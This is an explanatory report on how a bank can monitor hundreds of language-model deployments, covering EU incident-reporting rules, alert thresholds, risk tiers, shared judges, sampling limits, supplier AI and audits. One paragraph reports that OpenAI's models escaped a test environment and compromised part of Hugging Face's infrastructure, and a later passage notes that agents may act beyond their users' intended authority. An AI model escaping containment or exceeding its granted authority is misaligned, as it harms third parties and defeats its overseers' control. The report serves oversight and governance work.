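The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines. A provider normally has to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. So the bank should save the faulty version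 and its settings before trying a repair.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

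The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the sections on classifying high-risk systems and on deployers' duties start later. It will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Some providers will then report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A bank that builds on another company's model would normally report to a national authority.

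Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A bank using one of these models may learn of such an incident only from the news, so its contract should require the developer to tell the bank about incidents that affect its service.

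### Alerts that nobody reads

If the bank sent someone a message for every flag, that person would receive about 363 a day, most of them wrong, and would soon stop reading them carefully. This is called alert fatigue. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, doctors were about 30% less likely to accept a software reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Fatigue may not explain the whole effect, because complicated cases may produce both more reminders and more good reasons to reject them.

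Weekly comparisons also cause false alarms. Suppose the bank tracks 20 rules, each with a daily half-width of 20% of its usual rate. If it raised an alarm whenever a rule's weekly rate rose by more than 10.7%, the threshold the formula assumes, it would get about 26 false alarms a year even if the true rates never changed. Raising the threshold to 15%, the smallest change the bank can reliably detect, would cut this to about three. But a real rise of 15% would then trigger an alarm only half the time instead of 80% of the time. Pinterest alerts the person on duty only when the weekly change exceeds the smallest change it can reliably detect.

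The bank can also combine related alerts. The 360 extra flags from the page on early repayment should produce one message that names the page. The bank should contact staff at night only about outputs on its list of grave failures, and the rest can wait in a queue until morning. If 20 alerts of one type in a row have led to no action, staff should change the threshold or drop that alert.

### Failures found and left uncorrected

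Monitoring produces dated evidence of what the bank knew. If a reviewer marks a fee as wrong on 3 June and the page stays unchanged until September, a customer who was misled in August can argue that the bank could have prevented the loss. When data protection regulators set a fine, they also have to consider whether a company was negligent and what it did to limit the damage.

At least one EU rule explicitly requires providers to correct known problems. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system that was never intended for this purpose if such outputs are foreseeable and reproducible. In that case, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) requires the provider to have reasonable safeguards to prevent these outputs and to correct misuse that it has observed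 or that others have reported. The rule does not directly apply to a wrong repayment fee, but it shows how lawmakers can attach consequences to ignoring a report.

The bank can be liable for failures it never noticed, so it would be a mistake not to look for them. Moffatt, for example, did not have to prove that Air Canada already knew about its chatbot's error. Looking also lets the bank stop an error before it reaches more customers.

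Unread flags are a harder problem. If reviewers read 460 of the month's 10,890 flagged outputs, about 860 failures remain among the 10,430 they don't read. A court may or may not decide that an unread flag means the bank knew about the failure, but a claimant could ask why nobody had looked. The bank should have a written policy on which flagged outputs it reads and why, giving priority to those that could cause the most harm. Each confirmed failure should have a named person responsible for it and a deadline, perhaps one day for high severity and 30 days for low. If the bank decides not to correct a failure, such as a missing risk warning in an old answer that no longer matters to the customer, that person should record the reason.

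## Covering hundreds of deployments with limited staff

A large bank may have hundreds of deployments besides its website assistant, and it is unlikely to have a team of reviewers for each. It has to decide which deployments need close attention, what they can share, and how much of their output it can leave unread.

### Growing inventories and small teams

US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI "use cases". The lists aren't limited to language models, and they include planned and retired systems. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The large agencies averaged 211 each, up from 114 a year earlier.

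Part of this growth comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mostly because the agency added research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total would have risen by about 50%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024. It also reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses. Generative AI, which includes language models, has grown faster than other kinds. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110.

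The evidence for companies is weaker. ModelOp, which sells AI governance software, surveyed 100 AI leaders for *The Expanding AI Enterprise 2026* (2026). Companies most often reported between 101 and 250 uses of AI, whereas a year earlier most had reported fewer than 100.

The teams that oversee AI are usually small. For its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the IAPP, a professional association, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024. 78% expected their organisation to need one to ten people for AI governance in the following year, and 64% considered the budget too small. Privacy teams, which often take on this work, have shrunk. In a survey that ISACA, another professional association, published in January 2026, the median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Cisco (2026), which sells network and security products, surveyed more than 5,200 technology and security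 professionals and found that 23% of organisations had no dedicated AI governance committee.

Suppose the bank has 300 deployments and five people to oversee them. Each person oversees 60 deployments and has 2 hours and 40 minutes a month for each one, including time for approvals, alerts and reports.

### An inventory with owners and risk tiers

The bank first needs a list of its deployments. Each entry should give the purpose, audience, owner, model, instructions, data sources, tools, risk tier and date of last approval. Each entry also needs a permanent identifier, so that staff can still find an assistant's earlier failures if the bank renames it. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 federal AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists, partly because some agencies did not use permanent identifiers.

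The law requires the Federal Reserve to publish its list of AI uses at least once a year, according to its *AI Use Case Inventory*. A yearly update would be too slow for finding failures. The bank can keep its own list current by giving a team access to a model only after the team completes an entry, and by withdrawing access if the entry lapses.

The owner should be a named person who receives the alerts and has the authority to switch off the deployment. If that person leaves, the bank needs a replacement within days. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes how TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, appoints "data stewards" in each part of the business. They help colleagues submit impact assessments, which spares the central team some work.

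Risk tiers determine how much attention each deployment gets. The bank could base them on who sees the outputs and how much harm a bad one could do:

| Audience | Little harm possible | Serious harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Low: finds the rules on booking a meeting room | Medium: drafts letters that staff check before sending |
| Customers or the public | Medium: gives branch opening hours | High: quotes fees, shows balances and blocks cards |

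Boston Consulting Group treats AI uses that may involve children as high-risk even where the law does not. At Mastercard, a council of senior leaders reviews anything that an initial screening identifies as potentially high-risk.

Teams have an incentive to put their own deployments in a lower tier, and a loose definition makes this easier. US agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had treated as risky in 2024 but no longer labelled high-impact in 2025. In more than half of these cases, agencies said AI was not the principal basis. Eight uses moved the other way. FedScoop reported that agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. These changes don't prove that agencies were avoiding the rules, because the definition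 had changed.

Suppose a loan officer reads a model's summary of a customer's file before deciding on a loan. The bank could argue that the summary isn't the principal basis for the decision, because the officer makes it. But if the summary omits a recent pay rise, the customer may be refused the loan. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process. The bank should therefore put any deployment that contributes to a decision about a person in the top tier, even if only staff see its outputs.

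Financial regulators disagree about how much to prescribe. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that, from October 2027, institutions must assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them in proportion to their size. Under the draft, according to Fintech News Singapore, institutions were to keep accurate inventories and assess risks based on impact, complexity and reliance on the AI system.

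American bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that these tools need governance despite the exclusion. That seems right, since consumer protection and privacy laws still apply to what the assistant tells customers.

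### Shared logs and judges

Five people can't build separate monitoring software for 300 deployments. At Pinterest, staff set up each new measurement by filling in a configuration. Dobi and colleagues say it contains the policy, the data sources, the sampling settings, the judge's prompt and model, the gold set with its minimum scores, and the format of the results. The bank could use one rule against misleading statements for its mortgage and card assistants, and change only the product sheets that the judge consults.

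Sharing a judge also spreads its mistakes. If someone rewrites the shared rule badly, every deployment that uses it gets worse labels the same day. Pinterest tests its judge on the gold set whenever the underlying model changes. In its tests, recall differed by at least ten percentage points between individual models. The bank doesn't have the staff to build 300 gold sets, but it could build one for each high-risk deployment and one for each group of similar medium-risk deployments.

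All this depends on logs in a common format. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant whose organisation could not easily build shared monitoring tools because the way metrics were calculated varied from use to use. Other participants had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across many computers. The bank can avoid much of this trouble by approving a deployment only once its logs reach the central store in the right format.

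Pinterest also draws one daily sample and breaks it down by country, age of content and part of the site, so it doesn't need a new sample for each question. The bank can do the same by recording the deployment, product and language of every output that people read. However, a sample of 500 outputs from 230 deployments contains only about two from each on average, which is too few to judge any single deployment.

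### Changes that reopen approval

An approval applies to a deployment as it was on a particular day. What should trigger a new evaluation was still an open question in the workshops and papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. The bank could start with these five changes:

| Change | Example | What to check before it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer replaces the model behind the assistant | Answers to the regular test questions, and the judge's error rates |
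| Instructions | Staff add "mention fee waivers to customers in hardship" | Answers to the same questions before and after |
| Data source | The assistant starts to search old complaints | Personal data, outdated pages and access rights |
| Audience | A tool for branch staff opens to customers | The risk tier, followed by a full approval |
| New tool | The assistant can now order replacement cards | Whether it ever acts without the customer's confirmation |

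A change of audience is easy to overlook because the software may stay the same. Branch staff might notice that an answer about mortgages omits a condition, but customers probably won't.

Software can detect many of these changes by comparing the logs with the inventory. It should alert the owner if the logs show a model version or tool that the inventory doesn't list for that deployment.

If each of the 300 deployments changes once every two months, the bank will have 150 approvals to reconsider each month, which would take 600 hours at four hours each. For most low-risk deployments, software should therefore rerun the test questions and involve a person only if the answers get worse. Many small edits can add up to a large change, so the bank should also review each deployment in full periodically, perhaps yearly for high-risk ones.

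### Dividing 6,000 readings among 300 deployments

Suppose reviewers can read 6,000 outputs a month, which takes 200 hours at two minutes each. If they read 20 from every deployment and find no failures, the 95% upper limit for each one is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

For each deployment, the bank could say only that probably no more than about one output in seven is a failure. It would learn more by concentrating on the deployments that can do the most harm:

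| Deployments | Outputs read each month | Upper limit if reviewers find no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 high-risk, each measured separately | 400 each, 4,000 in total | 0.75% for each deployment |
| 60 medium-risk, in five groups of 12 | 300 per group, 1,500 in total | 1% for each group |
| 230 low-risk, in one pool | 500 in total | 0.6% for the pool |

The limits in the table come from the rule of three. They hold only if reviewers pick outputs at random from the whole deployment, group or pool.

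Reviewers would now read 400 of the website assistant's outputs a month, compared with 2,000 when they had only the assistant to monitor. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 400 contains no failures in 67% of months. After such a month, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.75%, or 7,500 failures a month. If reviewers found five failures in the 4,800 outputs they read over a year, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 0.24%. This narrower range is more useful, provided that the assistant hadn't changed much during the year.

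The limit for the pool can be misleading in a different way. Suppose the 230 low-risk deployments all produce the same number of outputs, and 229 of them never fail. The remaining one answers staff questions about parental leave and gets one in five wrong. The failure rate for the pool is then

20%/230 ≈ 0.09%

Each month the sample contains about two answers on parental leave, and reviewers will find no failures in 65% of months. Even if this assistant got every answer wrong, the pool's failure rate would be 0.43%, below the limit of 0.6%.

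The problem is worse for deployments with little traffic. If the pool produced 1,000,000 outputs a month and the parental leave assistant only 200 of them, reviewers would see one of its answers about every ten months. Grouping medium-risk deployments can also hide failures. If the 12 deployments in a group have equal traffic, one could fail 12% of the time even with a group limit of 1%. The bank should group deployments that share a model, instructions and data sources, because a fault in one is then more likely to affect the others.

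Automated flags can help because the judge labels every output. With its usual recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1%, the judge would flag about 1% of outputs from a deployment that never fails. For the parental leave assistant, it would flag

(20% × 90%) + (80% × 1%) = 18.8%

or about 38 of its 200 outputs instead of two. That would be hard to miss on a list of deployments ranked by their share of flagged outputs.

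This only works if the judge can recognise the failures. A judge that hasn't seen the bank's leave policy might flag right and wrong answers equally often, so the share flagged would stay near 1%. Other deployments will have many false flags. The judge might always flag 8% of a contract-drafting tool's outputs because of unusual legal wording, so the bank should compare each deployment with its own past as well as with the others.

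A new deployment has no earlier outputs to compare with, so reviewers should read 20 of its first ones. This gives them about a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in five outputs. If the bank adds 150 deployments a year, this takes about 250 readings a month, or half the readings planned for the pool. Reviewers should also read 20 more outputs from any low-risk deployment in which they find a failure. At the parental leave assistant's failure rate, they would find about four more failures, which would show that the first was not an isolated mistake. These extra readings should not count towards the pool's failure rate.

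### Approval before launch or monitoring afterwards

The bank also has to divide its staff's time between approving deployments and monitoring them. A full approval can prevent harm that monitoring would only record. Once the assistant has shown a customer someone else's account history, nobody can take the information back. Approval is also the only stage at which the bank can easily reject a bad idea. If a manager wanted a model to rate employees' loyalty from their emails, the ratings might all be polite and follow the written rules, so output checks would find nothing wrong, but a lawyer who read the proposal would probably object. Applying for approval also makes a team choose an owner, write rules and set up logs, which monitoring needs in order to work.

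Approval before launch misses rare failures, mistakes that begin later, and failures caused by unexpected questions. A rule requiring checks also doesn't guarantee that anyone carries them out. US agencies must provide information on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were limiting the risks. Some agencies may have done the checks without publishing them.

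The alternative is a light approval followed by continuous monitoring. Its supporters can argue that real traffic is the best test, since no set of invented questions includes everything customers will ask. Monitoring also continues after the model, the web pages and the customers have changed. It lets staff concentrate on the deployments that fail, whereas a long approval process has them spend most of their time on ones that would have been fine. Light approval also avoids long delays. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even research that is exempt from the usual review of studies involving people. Staff who wait that long may use a public chatbot instead.

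Monitoring misses the first harm by design. It may also miss rare failures in deployments with little traffic, failures the judge doesn't recognise, and unfair treatment that is visible only when someone compares many outputs. The loyalty ratings, for example, could continue undetected for years.

The bank does not have enough staff time to give every deployment a full approval. If a full approval takes 20 hours and the bank adds 150 deployments a year, approvals would take 250 hours a month, more than it has for reading outputs. If only the five new high-risk deployments each year got a full approval and the other 145 got a two-hour check, the total would fall to about 33 hours a month.

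FINRA suggests that brokerage firms consider a formal approval process involving business and technology experts, in addition to monitoring. For a high-risk deployment, the bank can combine the two by releasing it to 1% of customers first. Reviewers read the first 400 outputs, and the owner needs a second approval before opening it to everyone. This limits how many people a common fault affects, though the review will still miss most rare faults.

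### What central monitoring cannot see

The bank's central logs contain only the model calls that pass through its own systems, but many companies also buy software with AI built in. For example, the supplier of the bank's recruitment software might add a feature that summarises job applications. Because no one at the bank launched the feature, no one would add it to the inventory, and its outputs would stay on the supplier's servers.

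Participants in the NIST workshops reported that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Some struggled to check new features in existing products before they went live. It was also unclear when an AI feature is too minor to need monitoring. FedScoop reports that in 2026 some US agencies published separate lists of commercial AI products for the first time, alongside their 2025 inventories. The lists included features built into Adobe software and iPhones. Custom-built systems also depend heavily on suppliers. According to Brookings, contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses for which agencies gave details.

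CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's new guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed, operates or provides it. A bank's contracts should therefore require suppliers to give notice of new AI features, let the bank switch them off, and export logs in a usable format. If a supplier refuses to provide logs, the bank can still send test questions or invented job applications through the product, but it won't know how the product handled real ones.

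Rao and colleagues note that some employees use chatbots through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. A bank employee might photograph a complaint letter, ask a chatbot on her own phone for a reply, and send the result from her work email. The bank would have a record of the email but not of the prompt, which contained a customer's personal data. Blocking chatbot websites on the bank's computers may just lead more people to use their phones. A good approved tool and an anonymous survey about what staff use would probably help more. The bank should also check a sample of letters and emails to customers, however staff wrote them.

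An approved chatbot creates a smaller version of the same problem. More than three-quarters of major US agencies gave at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025, according to a White House budget official quoted by FedScoop. An agency's chatbot may be a single entry in its inventory, even if one employee uses it to tidy up meeting notes and another to assess benefit claims. Software that groups conversations by topic can help the bank find the riskier uses and give each its own entry and owner.

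Long tasks by AI agents may be hard to review even when they are fully logged. FINRA warns that the many steps in these tasks can make results difficult to trace or explain, and that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned the cost of monitoring such tasks. If an agent closes a dead customer's accounts in 150 steps and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each step, one task takes 50 minutes to review. Reviewing 400 such tasks would take 333 hours, which is more reviewer time than the bank has for all its deployments.

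Reviewers could read only the steps that changed something, such as a payment or a letter to the family. If each task has ten such steps and each step takes a minute to read, 400 tasks take about 67 hours. But the reviewer may then miss the reason for an error, such as a will that was misread in step 12. Logs are also harder to combine when several agents work on different computers, because messages between the computers take time and there may be no complete record of what every agent was doing at each moment. Official guidance on agents is still developing. Singapore's central bank plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what more it needs, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

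### Who checks the monitoring

Even where the bank can see everything, its staff may have reasons not to look closely. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Others pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents and may want to keep unfavourable information private.

The bank can reduce this problem by separating the people who run a deployment from those who measure it. If the owner's bonus depends on a low failure rate, the owner shouldn't choose the rules, the judge or the sample. At Pinterest, the labels used for measurement never lead to action against a post or user. The judge is also separate from the models that enforce the rules, so a team that changes an enforcement model can't directly change how the judge labels posts.

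Separate teams still work for the same company, so some people want outside audits. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team argues that existing laws rely mainly on companies' assessments of themselves. The company runs the test, chooses the method and defines what counts as harmful. Outsiders can't easily check the result because only the user and the company see a chatbot's conversations. They can collect public posts from a social network, but they may have to ask chatbot users to donate their conversations.

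Belli also warns against relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics. He prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take their own samples.

One objection to this is that privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent a company from sharing logs without its users' consent. The bank could partly answer this by having auditors read redacted conversations on its own computers. The comparison with food is also imperfect, because an inspector can test a loaf of bread against a legal limit, while participants in the NIST workshops complained that there were no standards to monitor AI systems against. An auditor could still check the bank's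 fees against its product sheets, but would have little basis for judging whether a joke was embarrassing. Finally, outside evaluations are often done only once, and the bank might change its assistant soon afterwards.

These objections limit what an audit can establish, but they don't make self-assessment any more trustworthy. An auditor who spends 20 hours reading 600 random outputs from the website assistant has a 55% chance of finding no failures, so this would be a poor check on the reported failure rate. That time would be better spent checking how the bank produced the rate. The auditor could draw the sample instead of letting the bank choose it, look for gaps in the logs, relabel flagged outputs that reviewers had passed, and add known failures to the queue without telling the reviewers. If the bank had dropped difficult outputs from its sample, these checks would have a good chance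 of revealing it.
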